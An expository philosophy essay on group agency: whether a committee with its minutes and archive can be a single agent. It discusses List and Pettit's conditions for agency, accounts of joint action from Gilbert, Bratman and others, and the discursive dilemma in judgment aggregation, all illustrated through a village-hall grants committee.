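# Whether groups of people combined with records and tools can constitute a single agent

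## What it means to ask whether a group is one agent

Group agency is the capacity of an organized group, such as a company, a court or a state, to act as a single agent with beliefs and goals of its own. Philosophers study it mainly in social ontology, the branch of metaphysics concerned with which social things exist and what they depend on. The candidates range from a pair of people to a nation, and Shussett's 2024 encyclopedia entry *Group Agency* puts more weight on a group's structure and how its members interact than on its size. Most of this work is about people. Organizations also rely on paper and software, but the role of minutes, files and databases in a group agent is much less clear.

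Suppose a small charity has a three-person grants committee, initially made up of Ines, Omar and Ruth. They meet once a month to read applications for money to repair village halls, vote on them, and record each decision in a minute book. The committee also keeps an archive of every application, referee's letter and set of accounts, which members can search by name, place or year. One seat changes hands every two years, so after six years none of the original members is left. In its fifteenth year, the committee rejects a hall's application because the hall never accounted for a grant it received in year four. None of the members at that time had heard of the earlier grant until one of them searched the archive for the hall's name.

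People naturally say that a committee remembered something. This may be literally true, or it may be shorthand for what three people did with a search tool.

### The minimal conditions

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, in their book *Group Agency* (2011), begin with agents in general and only then look for groups that fit. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, restates their definition. An agent is an entity, in some environment, that has at least:

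- representational states, which encode how it takes things to be (its beliefs);
- motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be (its desires or goals);
- a capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

Under this functionalist definition, a state counts as a belief because of its role in the system, whatever the system is made of. List describes biological, electronic and social "hardware" for agency, and expects the distinctions between them to blur as technology becomes part of social systems.

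A thermostat is the standard hard case. A sensor measures the room's temperature, a dial sets a target, and a switch turns on the heating when the temperature falls below the target. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, allows that this might be agency "in a very basic sense" but thinks that calling it agency adds little, because the thermostat can be explained mechanically. The bar for agency in this basic sense is therefore low, and a system that meets it may not be very different from one that doesn't.

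The vocabulary of belief and desire is useful for describing a person. For example, List believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and walks there. The belief and the desire explain the walk and show why it is reasonable. They also combine with other attitudes, so someone who learns that the kitchen has flooded will give up on the tea or find boots.

The committee treats the hall as a bad risk, and this guides its vote as a belief would. Its goal, which the founding members wrote on the first page of the minute book, is to keep as many halls open as the money allows. It also acts, since the charity's treasurer pays out when the committee approves a grant and not otherwise. The committee therefore seems to pass the test, but two details complicate this. Before the search, no member knew about the missing accounts. The goal also need not be any member's own, since Ruth may care only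 about the halls in her valley and still vote by the rule on page one.

Not every set of people is an agent. List gives the example of the shoppers who happen to be in a supermarket at a given moment. They have no structure through which anything could function as a belief or goal of the whole set.

These conditions define what a group agent is, and List separates this from the practical question of how a group becomes one. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds a puzzle in how a group becomes an agent. On Pettit's account, a set of individuals does so by undertaking to reason at the level of the group. But undertaking something looks like an act, and it is hard to see how the set could perform it without already being an agent. The puzzle seems minor for the committee, because Ines, Omar and Ruth can agree as three individuals to vote and keep minutes.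 This requires only the kind of shared intention that people have when they carry a piano downstairs together.

### Four things that agency is not

**Consciousness.** The three conditions do not include feeling. List distinguishes awareness, which is having information and being able to use and report it, from experience, which is there being something it is like to be the thing in question. A group agent can easily have awareness. The FBI, for example, can be aware of some facts in an investigation and unaware of others. But List tentatively argues that groups have almost no experience in this sense.

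The argument borrows from integrated information theory, a disputed theory of consciousness from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his collaborators, which ties experience to a quantity called Φ. In the simplified version that List uses, calculating Φ involves comparing the ways to cut a system into two sets of components, A and B. For each cut, one holds the present state of A fixed, sets B at random, and measures how uncertain the next state of A becomes. This gives EI(B→A), the dependence of A on B. EI(A→B) is found the same way in the other direction. Φ is the sum EI(A→B) + EI(B→A) at the cut where that sum, divided by the size of the smaller set, is lowest. The division keeps uneven cuts from having an advantage. A high Φ means that the system can't be divided into two parts that have little effect on each other.

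Groups are easily divided into parts that work independently. If Ruth started voting by coin toss, Ines and Omar would still read applications and vote sensibly, and most of the committee's thinking happens inside individual members' heads. List expects the Φ of a real organization to be far lower than that of a mouse's brain. The theory also postulates that consciousness exists only at the level where Φ is highest, which in a committee would presumably be the individual member.

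All of this depends on a theory that may be wrong, although List needs only the weaker claim that a high Φ is necessary for rich experience. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued, partly on other grounds, that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. *What it might be like to be a group agent*, a reply to List, holds that groups could at least in principle reach the required integration. List already allows that a science-fiction group could do so, so the two positions may differ little. Whether the committee is an agent does not depend on which position is right. Defining an agent as conscious would rule out most groups, but only by stipulation.

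**Legal personality.** A legal person is whatever the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, distinguishes this status from legal agency, the ability to create or change rights and duties by acting. A newborn is a legal person but cannot sign a contract. People in non-responsive states also remain legal persons although they pursue nothing, so legal personality can outlast agency even in List's thin sense. Conversely, the committee makes its own decisions but has no separate existence in law; the charity is the legal person and owns the money.

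Moral responsibility requires more than agency. A dog scratches at a door because it believes there is food behind it and wants the food. The dog is an agent, but we don't hold it morally responsible for damaging the door. According to List, an agent is fit to bear responsibility only if it can also make judgments about right and wrong and respond to them, has the information to assess its choices (or reasonable access to it), and has control over which option it takes. A committee could meet these conditions if, say, it had a working procedure for hearing complaints of unfairness and reversing its decisions.

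Much of the interest in group agency comes from cases where serious harm occurs but nobody seems to bear enough of the blame. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987 and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List argues that this lack of individual responsibility does not show that the company was a responsible agent, since a hurricane also does damage for which nobody is responsible, and that does not make the hurricane a responsible agent. We first have to establish whether an entity has the capacities that responsible agency requires.

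Intelligence and agency are different properties. When visitors to a fair each write down a guess at the weight of an ox, the average may well be more accurate than nearly every individual guess. The crowd is intelligent in that narrow sense, but as a group it has no goals and takes no action. The grants committee might misjudge builders' estimates year after year and still be an agent, though not a very intelligent one. Alan Turing's test for intelligence is whether a machine's behaviour could pass for that of a thinking person, while the best-known test for agency is whether attributing beliefs and goals to a system helps to predict what it does. List expects systems that do well on one test to do well on the other, if the tests are suitably matched, but a correlation between the two properties is no reason to treat them as one.

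### What a record can do

Here, a record is any lasting trace that members can consult. The committee's records serve three functions, and any one of them can fail while the others continue.

The most obvious use of records is to store content. A box of loose, undated letters is enough for this. If the letters show that a hall never sent its accounts, that information remains in the box after everyone who knew it has left.

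Records can also show the order in which decisions were made. Suppose the committee once resolved to give no grant above £5,000 and another time to allow grants of up to £8,000. Even if both resolutions are recorded in full, nobody can tell which is in force without knowing their order, and the committee has two contradictory policies. A minute book with numbered pages solves this because it is a log, a record that lists events or decisions in order and that people only add to. A register that lists "decision 41, decision 42" can preserve the order of the decisions even after the file containing their text has burned.

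The remaining job is to make content findable. Fifteen years of monthly meetings produce 180 sets of minutes. The line about the missing accounts could be in one of them, legible and correctly filed, and have no effect because no member has a reason to open that page. With the archive's search, a member can find the line, and it can then change a vote. On a functionalist view, a state counts as a belief only because of the part it plays in action, so a line that nobody will ever find can't count as one.

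### The possible answers

One answer is that there are only individuals. Fourie traces the strongest sustained form of this view to the philosopher Manuel Velasquez, who argues that a corporation's actions always originate in its members, and that the corporation carries out and at most shapes what they intend. On this view, only people have beliefs and purposes that literally reside in a conscious mind. Groups have them "as if", either by analogy or because treating groups this way is legally convenient. When a committee is said to remember something, a member has looked it up. The separation of agency from consciousness matters here, because Velasquez would reject List's definition from the outset. The issue is still open enough that Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks in a subtitle whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory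 with an evolutionary account of how individuals come to align their intentions.

List and Pettit think that there are group agents and that they are made of people. In *Group agency and social ontology*, a summary of the project, List claims that good social science often has to ascribe attitudes to groups, but that group agency still has "individualistic" foundations. They hold that what a group believes and does supervenes on what its members believe and do, given the way the group is organized. One set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second does. Written records may be a problem for this view. Imagine two committees with the same rules, whose members are alike in every attitude, but only one of which has a note about missing accounts in its archive. If the two committees already differ in what they believe, their members' attitudes do not determine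 what each committee believes, even under the same rules. A defender can reply that the archive is part of the group's organization, or that the committees believe the same things until somebody searches the archive.

A bolder answer is that the agent consists of people and things together, so that the archive is as much a part of the committee as Omar is. Few philosophers of group agency start from this view. Shussett calls it a relatively fringe view that the groups in question need not be groups of humans, and counting a filing cabinet as a member seems even more fringe. But the functionalist definition does not obviously rule it out. If a state is a belief because of the role it plays, and records in the archive play that role, then anyone who excludes the archive from the agent has to explain why.

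Finally, "agent" may be only a more or less useful description. The label is almost useless for the thermostat, somewhat useful for the committee and very useful for a person. On this approach, which grows out of Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, whether the archive is part of the agent depends on whether including it improves predictions of the group's behavior. List disagrees and treats successful prediction as evidence of agency, not as agency itself.

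### One thing, and an agent

List defines an agent as "an entity" with beliefs, goals and the power to act, which presupposes that there is one thing to have them. Whether something is an agent is a separate question from what makes many things one, and the answers above mix the two. A boulder, for example, is one thing but has no goals. Similarly, Velasquez could grant that a corporation is one thing, with a name and a bank account, and still deny that any action originates in it.

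Some theories of agency require an agent to be a distinct individual. Fourie describes an enactivist account, which grounds agency in the way living systems organize themselves. On this account, a system must set its own boundary with its surroundings rather than leave an observer to draw it. The system must also actively regulate its exchanges with the environment and have norms that come from its own conditions of existence. A charity's committee that elects its own new members comes a little closer to setting its own boundary than one whose members the trustees appoint.

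Keeping these questions separate helps show why some quick arguments fail. The archive can be indispensable to the committee's decisions without being part of the committee, just as a person needs air to live but air is not part of the person. An unclear boundary also does not show that there is no agent. Φ is useful here, though List did not intend it for this purpose. It measures how far a system resists being divided in two, which is a kind of unity. List thinks that companies and courts have very little of this unity but are still agents.

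Whether a group is one agent also depends on its unity over time. Shussett reports List and Pettit's distinction between a mere collection, which becomes a different collection when its membership changes, and a group whose identity can survive such changes. The grants committee of year fifteen has no members in common with that of year one. A chain of overlapping terms of office, a set of rules, and a minute book continued by later members link the two.

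## Acting together without forming a new agent

Ines, Omar and Ruth can go for a walk together as well as sit on a committee. Few people would say that the walk creates a fourth agent, but it differs from three people happening to take the same path at the same speed. Philosophers call walking together a joint action, and they disagree about what makes it different. Most of their accounts involve only separate people with suitable intentions, though one comes close to saying that the walkers form something new.

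Gilbert (1990), in *Walking Together*, looks for the difference between walking together and walking side by side by adding one condition at a time. Sue is out alone when Jack begins to walk a foot away from her. Each would like this to continue, but neither knows what the other wants, so they are not yet walking together. Gilbert then supposes that their wishes are common knowledge, meaning roughly that both are fully in the open, and thinks that even this falls short. If Jack draws ahead, Sue may find him foolish or inconsiderate, but she is not yet entitled to tell him off. People who are on a walk together have that entitlement and know they have it.

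People acting together can make the same movements as people acting separately. *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior* (Ludwig 2007) quotes an example from John Searle in which people in a park all run to a shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, a ballet company makes exactly the same movements as part of a performance. Searle concludes that the difference must lie in what the people intend.

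### Intentions and plans

On Searle's account, each dancer has an intention of the form "we intend that we do A", along with an intention to do a particular part of A. This "we-intention" belongs to an individual, because Searle doesn't believe in group minds. But he thinks it is a basic kind of intention that can't be reduced to ordinary "I intend" states, even combined with beliefs about what everyone else intends.

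Searle's main argument is a counterexample to an earlier account by Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller. They held, roughly, that a group member has the intention needed for acting together if she intends to do her part, believes that the conditions for success hold, and believes that the members mutually believe this. Searle imagines a graduating business school class that has learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand. Each graduate intends to help humanity by pursuing his own selfish interests, and knows that the others intend the same. The graduates seem to meet Tuomela and Miller's conditions, but they aren't cooperating.

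Tuomela's later theory treats the graduates differently. People who act in what he calls the we-mode think and act as members of the group, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* entry reports that they must share a reason that belongs to the group. The graduates don't meet this requirement because they have only private reasons. The requirement may be too strong, since legislators from rival parties can pass a law together even when each side finds the other's reasons unacceptable. Tuomela could perhaps answer that the legislators share a more general reason, such as the legislature's need to settle the matter.

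Searle's we-intentions have a different weakness. Someone can have one while hallucinating a partner, so having one isn't enough for acting together. Ludwig imagines three inmates of distant asylums who each dream that an angel has assigned them a part in blowing up the Golden Gate Bridge with unknown accomplices. They escape, plant their explosives on the same day by coincidence, and destroy the bridge. Each seems to have the intention that Searle describes, but they did not intentionally destroy the bridge together, because some relation between them was missing.

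Michael Bratman tries to supply the relation using only ordinary planning. A person who plans to visit her sister in Boston next month can leave the journey from the airport for later, but she has to buy a ticket in time and can't also be in Paris. Plans are partial, and rationality requires people to fill them in, keep them consistent and not reopen them without new information. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, then gives five conditions that together suffice for two people to share an intention to travel to Boston:

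1. Each intends that they travel there together, in a neutral sense of "together" that also covers two people who are merely on the same plane.
2. Each intends that this happen partly by way of the other's intention. (Throwing the other person into the trunk of a car doesn't count.)
3. Each intends that it happen through subplans that mesh, and with each responding to the other in ways that keep the joint trip on track.
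4. Each person's intention will persist, other things equal, if and only if the other's does.
5. All of this is largely in the open, so that each can know it from evidence.

Ordinary rationality explains why the travellers help each other. If one needs help with the luggage, the other has to help or give up a means to something she intends, because she intends her companion's part in the trip as well as her own. The two may have different reasons for going. The graduates don't meet the conditions, since each pursues his own interest without reference to anyone else.

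Intending that *we* do something may seem odd, because people can intend only what they take to be up to them, and whether one person travels with another is partly up to the other. Velleman's *How To Share An Intention* (1997) answers with conditional intentions, in which each person commits to the trip on condition that the other does. A common worry is that two conditional commitments may not settle whether the trip happens. Bratman relies instead on the fourth condition. Each person can reasonably predict that the other will keep the intention if she keeps hers, much as someone can intend to sunbathe this afternoon given a good forecast.

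Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient for acting together, so he can accept that there are other psychological routes to it. To refute him, a critic would have to find people who meet all five conditions and still aren't acting together.

### Joint commitment

Gilbert thinks there are such people, because nothing in the five conditions gives Sue her right to complain. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) replaces those conditions with a joint commitment. A and B have a collective goal G when they are jointly committed to endorse G "as a body", which means that their separate words and actions are to imitate those of a single endorser of G. In the basic case, they create the commitment by openly expressing their readiness for it in conditions of common knowledge. People act together if and only if each acts in light of such a commitment in order to promote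 G. Unless they have a special understanding, no party can cancel the commitment alone.

The graduates have expressed no such readiness, so on this account, too, they are not acting together. More surprisingly, the account implies that people can have a collective goal that none of them personally wants to reach. Suppose Marta and José have agreed to walk to the bank, but Marta secretly plans to start a quarrel halfway there, and José plans to complain about his knee. Gilbert says getting to the bank is still their goal.

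Bratman (2022), in *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, replies that Marta and José's real intentions would explain why their walk breaks down, while a shared intention is supposed to explain why people coordinate. This seems right about explanation, but it leaves open whether they owe each other anything. Bratman accepts that their agreement may create obligations, but he thinks these need a separate defence and are not part of what acting together is. Gilbert's account also faces a charge of circularity, because openly expressing readiness to one another already looks like something the parties do together.

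### One event, several agents

Grammar seems to offer a quick argument for group agents. In "I built a boat", the subject names the agent. "We built a boat" differs only in having a plural subject, so the agent should be whatever "we" names. Ludwig (2007), in *Collective Intentional Behavior from the Standpoint of Semantics*, argues that this misreads the sentence, which has two meanings:

- *Separately*: for each x among us, there is an event e such that e is a building of a boat and x alone is the agent of e.
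- *Together*: there is an event e such that e is a building of a boat, each x among us is an agent of e, and nobody else is.

The two readings differ only in the order of "for each" and "there is", the same ambiguity as in "everyone loves someone". On the second reading there is one event with several agents, and no further agent made up of them. Ludwig's analysis removes one reason to believe in plural agents, but it can't prove that there are none.

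People can act together in this sense without meaning to, as when they poison the environment, and the graduates might even help humanity this way. Ludwig says that to do something together *intentionally*, each person must intend that they all bring the event about according to a plan they share. For example, two house painters each want to use Sherman-Williams paint, but each wrongly thinks the other insists on Benjamin Moore, so each secretly swaps the paint in the other's can. They end up using Sherman-Williams, but they don't intentionally do so together, because each assumed they had no such plan in common.

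In Ludwig's account, several people share an event, but each has their own intention. Butterfill (2025), in *Three strategies for shared intention*, describes the bolder possibility that a single intention might have two subjects, just as two siblings have one parent.

Stoutland (2008), in *The Ontology of Social Agency*, thinks that Ludwig's kind of individualism leaves out the actions of groups themselves. Four musicians each play a part, but only the group plays the whole quartet, and only a parliament passes a law. Ludwig can accept that there is one performance and that no single musician gave it. He and Stoutland still disagree about whether the group is an agent of the performance in addition to the four musicians.

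### Partners who leave and colleagues who never meet

Suppose José turns round halfway to the bank and goes home without a word. Gilbert holds that he has wronged Marta, because he needed her agreement to drop out without fault, and that their commitment still stands. He would have been free to leave if they had had an understanding such as "as long as it suits us both". The obligation isn't a moral one, so he may still have been right to leave. Many philosophers nevertheless find it too strong to require the other party's agreement, and some would let either party withdraw when circumstances change.

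Bratman thinks José is irrational if he still intends that they walk to the bank while knowingly making it impossible. If he has changed his mind, the shared intention has ended, and any complaint from Marta must rest on something else, such as a promise or her reliance on him. Bratman imagines devotees of Ayn Rand who play in a string quartet while insisting that they have no obligations to each other. They can still play beautifully together, which is hard to explain if such obligations are essential to acting together.

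The remaining accounts address José's obligations less fully. Searle can allow that Marta's we-intention continues in her head after José leaves. On Ludwig's analysis, her intention just fails because it required both of them as agents. In Tuomela's terms, José has stopped acting on the pair's reason.

A large firm, such as a shipping company with ten thousand employees in forty ports, most of whom never meet, is harder to explain with most of these theories. Bratman sets larger groups aside, and it is difficult to see how a crane driver could have intentions that depend on those of thousands of strangers. Searle can attribute a we-intention to the driver, but says little about what connects it to everyone else's. The we-mode could extend to the whole firm if its staff really acted on the firm's reasons.

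Gilbert allows joint commitments among people who don't know of one another. They can also openly express readiness to let one person's decisions commit them all, and taking a job might count as expressing this. Ludwig compares the dreaming inmates with three strangers whom an organizer recruits separately for the same attack. The recruits do act together intentionally, because each can think of the others as "the people recruited for this job". A firm's employees can think of each other in much the same way. Ludwig postpones analyzing sentences about General Motors, but he expects a similar analysis to work.

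But many employees may not care what the firm is trying to do. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, requires only that they go along with their roles and foresee that doing so contributes to what the group does. A worker who takes the job because the alternative is starvation can meet this condition. If Pettit is right, a group agent doesn't need every member to share an intention in Bratman's or Gilbert's sense.

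### Why joint action is not enough

Pettit also argues that people can act together without forming a group agent. In his example, a child is drowning, nobody on the beach can reach her alone, and the obvious plan is to form a human chain. The bystanders form one and save her. They act jointly, but only in this single episode. Nothing about the group determines what it would have done with a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. One could only guess what plan these helpful people would have come up with.

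An agent must pursue its goals flexibly. A sunflower following the sun does not qualify, but Pettit does count a simple robot that can find fallen bottles of different shapes and stand them upright. The people on the beach have a plan for the chain but no "plan for making plans", and what they decide together on one occasion need not be consistent with what they decide on the next. Bratman's norms require each person to keep her own plans consistent, including those for the rescue, but they don't give the group a lasting set of beliefs and goals. A group agent has such a set and an established way of revising it, even as its members change. The grants committee has both, so its members would handle an application unlike any they had seen by reading it, voting, and applying the rule on page one.

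Stoutland applies the word "agent" more broadly but makes a similar distinction. The "we" who nailed up a board lasts only as long as the act, whereas a senate outlives its members. Four people who play a quartet one evening can later found the Toledo Quartet, which may continue after all of them have left.

For Gilbert, even two people on a walk together, Sue and Jack, are a "plural subject", a pool of wills dedicated as one to a goal, and any plural subject is a social group. They soon have other things in common. If Jack remarks on the terrific weather and Sue agrees, she can later tell a friend that "we" think it's great. If Jack keeps letting Sue choose the way at forks in the path, this becomes a principle they share, and if he later takes the lead, she can object that the decisions were supposed to be hers. They can even have political problems, such as whether Sue is forcing her slow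 pace on Jack.

This is good evidence that joint action can produce shared attitudes that last longer than a single step. It doesn't show that every walk produces them, or that a few of them make an agent. The rule about forks is the most interesting part because it is a small plan for making plans. It settles who would choose even at a fork the pair never reach. By Pettit's test, adopting this procedure moves Sue and Jack closer to group agency.

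### Agreements on paper

None of these accounts requires anything in writing. For Bratman, two people's intentions may depend on each other because they exchanged promises, or because the trip would be no fun alone. A written itinerary could help their subplans mesh and bring them into the open, but it would not be a shared plan until they adopted it. Ludwig likewise requires a plan that each participant has or will develop, though it can be as abstract as "reform campaign financing". Searle places the whole intention in the individual's head, so a document could only prompt it. For Tuomela, a charter could state the reason that the group's members are to share.

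Gilbert treats an agreement as a kind of joint commitment. Signing a document would be one way for the parties to express their readiness to commit. If they lost the document, they would presumably remain committed, because they would not have jointly decided to cancel the agreement.

Velleman gives writing the largest role. As Shussett summarizes the view, a commitment to act can exist in speech or writing and need not be a mental state. People share a commitment by making it public, and two spoken decisions can combine into one. A signed document could then be part of the shared intention itself.

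The goal on page one of the committee's minute book is a standing plan that no current member wrote. On Velleman's view, the writing itself might carry the commitment if later members publicly make it theirs. On Bratman's view, each new member must adopt the plan in her own mind. Ruth, who cares only about the halls in her valley, can do this for her own reasons, provided she intends that the committee follow the plan.

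## How a group can hold judgments its members do not

The grants committee's goal is written on page one of its minute book, but its three members can share that goal and still disagree about the facts. The committee needs a way to combine their three sets of opinions into one. Majority voting is the obvious choice, but it can go wrong even when every member reasons perfectly.

Suppose the committee's policy is to pay for a repair if and only if the hall would close without it and the builder's estimate is sound. All three members accept this policy. They then consider a hall with a leaking roof:

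| | Would the hall close without the repair? | Is the estimate sound? | Should the committee pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Ruth | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent. Omar thinks the hall is in danger but distrusts the estimate, while Ruth trusts the estimate but thinks the hall would survive. The majority accepts both conditions for paying but rejects payment, so its answers are inconsistent. Ines and Omar form the majority on closure, Ines and Ruth form the majority on the estimate, and only Ines belongs to both.

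In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) credits the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager with identifying this problem in courts with several judges. One of their cases shows that it also arises when either of two reasons would be enough to justify a decision. The law requires a retrial if the evidence was inadmissible or the confession was involuntary. One judge believes only that the evidence was inadmissible, another believes only that the confession was involuntary, and a third believes neither. Two of the three favor a retrial, but a majority rejects each ground for it.

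Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group can follow the majority of its members on every question, or it can keep its views consistent, but it can't be certain of doing both.

### The impossibility theorem

*Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) asks whether any similar rule does better than majority voting. In the paper, an aggregation rule takes each member's judgments on a list of propositions and returns one set of judgments for the group. A judgment is plain acceptance, with no degrees of confidence, and combining probabilities is a separate problem. The group has at least two members, and the list includes two basic propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. For the committee, P is "the hall would close without the repair" and Q is "the estimate is sound". Under its policy, accepting "P and Q" amounts to agreeing to pay.

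List and Pettit place three conditions on the rule:

- *Universal domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of members' judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if the members swap their sets of judgments among themselves.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for all propositions and all combinations of judgments.

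They also want the group's judgments to meet the same standards as its members' judgments. A set of judgments is complete if it includes each proposition on the list or its negation, and consistent if it never includes both. It is deductively closed if it includes everything on the list that follows logically from what it includes. The theorem is that no aggregation rule satisfying universal domain, anonymity and systematicity always produces complete, consistent and deductively closed group judgments.

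The proof begins with systematicity, which makes the group's judgment on a proposition depend only on which members accept it. By anonymity, it doesn't matter who those members are, so only their number matters. If two propositions have equally many supporters, the group must therefore accept both or neither.

In the committee's table, two members accept P, two accept Q, and two accept the negation of "P and Q", so the committee must accept all three of these or none of them. If it accepts all three, deductive closure also commits it to "P and Q", which contradicts the negation it has accepted. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", since it hasn't accepted the negation. But P follows from "P and Q", so it must also accept P, which contradicts the assumption that it accepts none of the three.

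To extend this to any larger odd number of members, we can add people in pairs, with one person in each pair accepting both P and Q and the other rejecting both. Each pair adds one supporter to P, one to Q and one to the negation of "P and Q", so the three still have equal support. In an even-numbered group, if half the members accept "P and Q" and half accept its negation, the group must accept both or neither, so it is either inconsistent or incomplete.

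The proof doesn't rely on majorities, so the theorem also applies to a two-thirds rule. Every rule of this kind fails for some combination of opinions, but the theorem doesn't show that such combinations are common. A committee of like-minded people might vote for twenty years without encountering one.

### Ways out

Any solution has to give up at least one of the conditions. Under the *premise-based* procedure, the committee votes on closure and on the estimate, and its judgment on payment follows logically from the results. It pays for the roof, although Omar and Ruth would both refuse. This violates systematicity, since two votes in favor are enough to pass a premise, while the judgment on payment ignores the votes about payment. List and Pettit add that the premises must be logically independent and that members have to agree on which propositions count as premises. Logic alone does not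 determine which ones do. Someone who is very sure that the committee shouldn't pay may reasonably start from that judgment and conclude that one of the premises must be false.

Under the *conclusion-based* procedure, the members weigh the conditions privately and vote only on payment, and the committee refuses to pay. If it takes no position on the conditions, its judgments are incomplete, and its secretary will have trouble explaining the refusal to the hall. Most members think the hall is in danger, and most think the estimate is fine. If the committee adopts these majority views, it contradicts itself again.

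Requiring more than a simple majority also sacrifices completeness. When there are *k* questions, a rule that accepts only what more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members accept never produces a contradiction. For the committee's three questions, that means more than two-thirds. If more than two-thirds of the members accept each of three propositions, fewer than a third reject each one, so at least one member accepts all three. Since that member is consistent, the propositions can't conflict. In a committee of three, however, "more than two-thirds" means everyone, and the members don't all agree on anything about the roof, so the committee would reach no judgment about it.

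The members could instead give up anonymity and let Ines decide everything. Or they could talk until their opinions align. List and Pettit describe a precise version of this, in which an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. Majority voting then gives the group the same judgments as the member in the middle, which are consistent. Our three members can't be arranged this way, because the votes on closure and on the estimate would put Ruth at one end and Omar at the other, but then Ines, in the middle, would be the only one in favor of paying.

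*Sequential priority* applies the idea of priority to time. The members take the questions one by one. If their earlier judgments already settle a question, they accept the answer that follows. Otherwise they take a majority vote. This keeps the committee consistent, but the results depend on the order of the questions:

| Order of the questions | Would close? | Estimate sound? | Pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
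| Closure and estimate, then payment | Yes | Yes | Yes, without a vote |
| Closure and payment, then estimate | Yes | No, without a vote | No |
| Estimate and payment, then closure | No, without a vote | Yes | No |

The three rows exactly match the opinions of Ines, Omar and Ruth, so whoever sets the agenda can choose whose opinions the committee adopts without anyone changing their mind.

In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, List shows that a strong form of this effect occurs exactly when the decision-maker's initial views are jointly inconsistent, as the majority's are in the first table. An individual with inconsistent views can have the same problem. List also proves that under some conditions groups cannot avoid it, and that it leaves them open to manipulation of the agenda.

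Sequential priority is also rigid. As Townsend explains, Pettit objects that a rational person who notices an unwelcome consequence of her beliefs will sometimes give up one of those beliefs, and a group that follows the rule strictly can never do this. Pettit prefers a *straw vote*, in which the members vote provisionally on a question and compare the result with their earlier votes. If the result is consistent with those votes, they adopt it for the time being. If it isn't, they identify the smallest set of votes that conflict and discuss which to reject.

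After voting not to pay for the roof, the committee would find that the decision clashes with its views on closure and the estimate. Omar might persuade the others that the builder has underestimated the cost of the timber, or they might decide to pay after all. A group could also have a subcommittee check its judgments for consistency, or draw up all the consistent sets of judgments for the members to choose from. No method guarantees that the members will agree. If nobody will give way, Pettit thinks, the group fails as an agent and may have to dissolve.

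### Why consistency depends on past judgments

So far the committee has dealt with the roof at a single meeting, but the process could easily take a year. In March, the members rank halls by urgency and decide that this hall would close without the repair. In June, they review many estimates and accept the builder's figures. In September, the application comes up for payment.

Under sequential priority, the committee's decisions in March and June already settle the question of payment, so the treasurer can send the money without another vote. But the members have to know what those decisions were. If they have forgotten and the minutes are missing, they will vote on payment and refuse it. The committee will then have contradicted itself without anyone noticing, even though its members voted just as they would have at a single meeting.

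They also need to know the order of the decisions, as with the two limits on grants. Three undated slips of paper might record that the hall would close, that the estimate is sound, and that the committee won't pay. Nobody could tell from the slips alone which decision came last and should have followed from the other two.

The straw vote also depends on records, because members can't compare a new vote with old ones they can't find. They have to record any judgment they withdraw too, or they will keep checking new votes against a view the committee no longer holds.

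Three people with good memories could do all this for some time without writing anything down. In his 2003 chapter, Pettit denies that a group has a memory of its own, although it can endorse what its members remember. But the grants committee replaces all its members within six years, so someone has to pass the old decisions on, in speech or in writing. List and Pettit describe a party's earlier judgments as "a matter of record", but they don't ask what happens to the party if it loses the record.

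Missing minutes also make the earlier problem for supervenience worse. If two committees have members with matching opinions and both follow sequential priority, but only one has the March and June decisions in its minutes, one will pay in September and the other will refuse. Pettit can say that the members' judgments in March and June count as facts about individuals. This seems right, but it means that present members' opinions and procedures don't by themselves determine what the group thinks.

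### From the theorem to a group agent

Pettit uses the dilemma to argue that some groups are agents distinct from their members. In outline:

1. A group that pursues a purpose over time has to act on judgments, and its past judgments will bear on new questions.
2. To pursue its purpose effectively, and to be credible, the group must keep its judgments consistent over time.
3. No rule that simply follows the members' views on each question, as majority voting does, can guarantee this.
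4. So the group's judgments must be able to depart from its members' judgments on the same questions.
5. A group that keeps its judgments consistent in this way, and acts on them, is an agent distinct from its members.

The opening premise may seem false of groups that agree on what to do without agreeing why. If the members of a club vote for a new roof for different reasons, the club has adopted no premises that its decision could contradict. Pettit accepts this about any single decision but thinks the problem returns over time. Suppose a political party votes in March not to raise taxes, in June to spend more on defense, and in September on whether to increase other spending. The first two votes limit how it can consistently vote on the third, whatever its members' reasons were. A group could avoid the problem if its decisions were unrelated, but that is hard when they all draw on the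 same budget.

Townsend challenges the demand for consistency further. Suppose a television station asks three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace one of two regular programs. Two want the diving, but a majority wants to keep the first program, and a majority wants to keep the second. This has the same structure as the committee's table, but nobody would call the viewers irrational. Each majority is a different pair of viewers, and the pairs disagree. It seems we can call the committee's answers irrational only if we already think of the committee as a single thing that ought to be consistent, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

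The best reply, which Townsend largely accepts, is that the committee has a purpose and the viewers don't. If the viewers bought the station, they would have to decide what to broadcast, and so would have to deal with the pattern. The committee's treasurer, likewise, can't both pay for the roof and not pay for it. Each member of the committee wants the halls to stay open, so each has a reason to remove contradictions that get in the way, even before there is any group agent. This doesn't require perfect consistency, and Pettit allows that a group may occasionally live with a contradiction, as people do.

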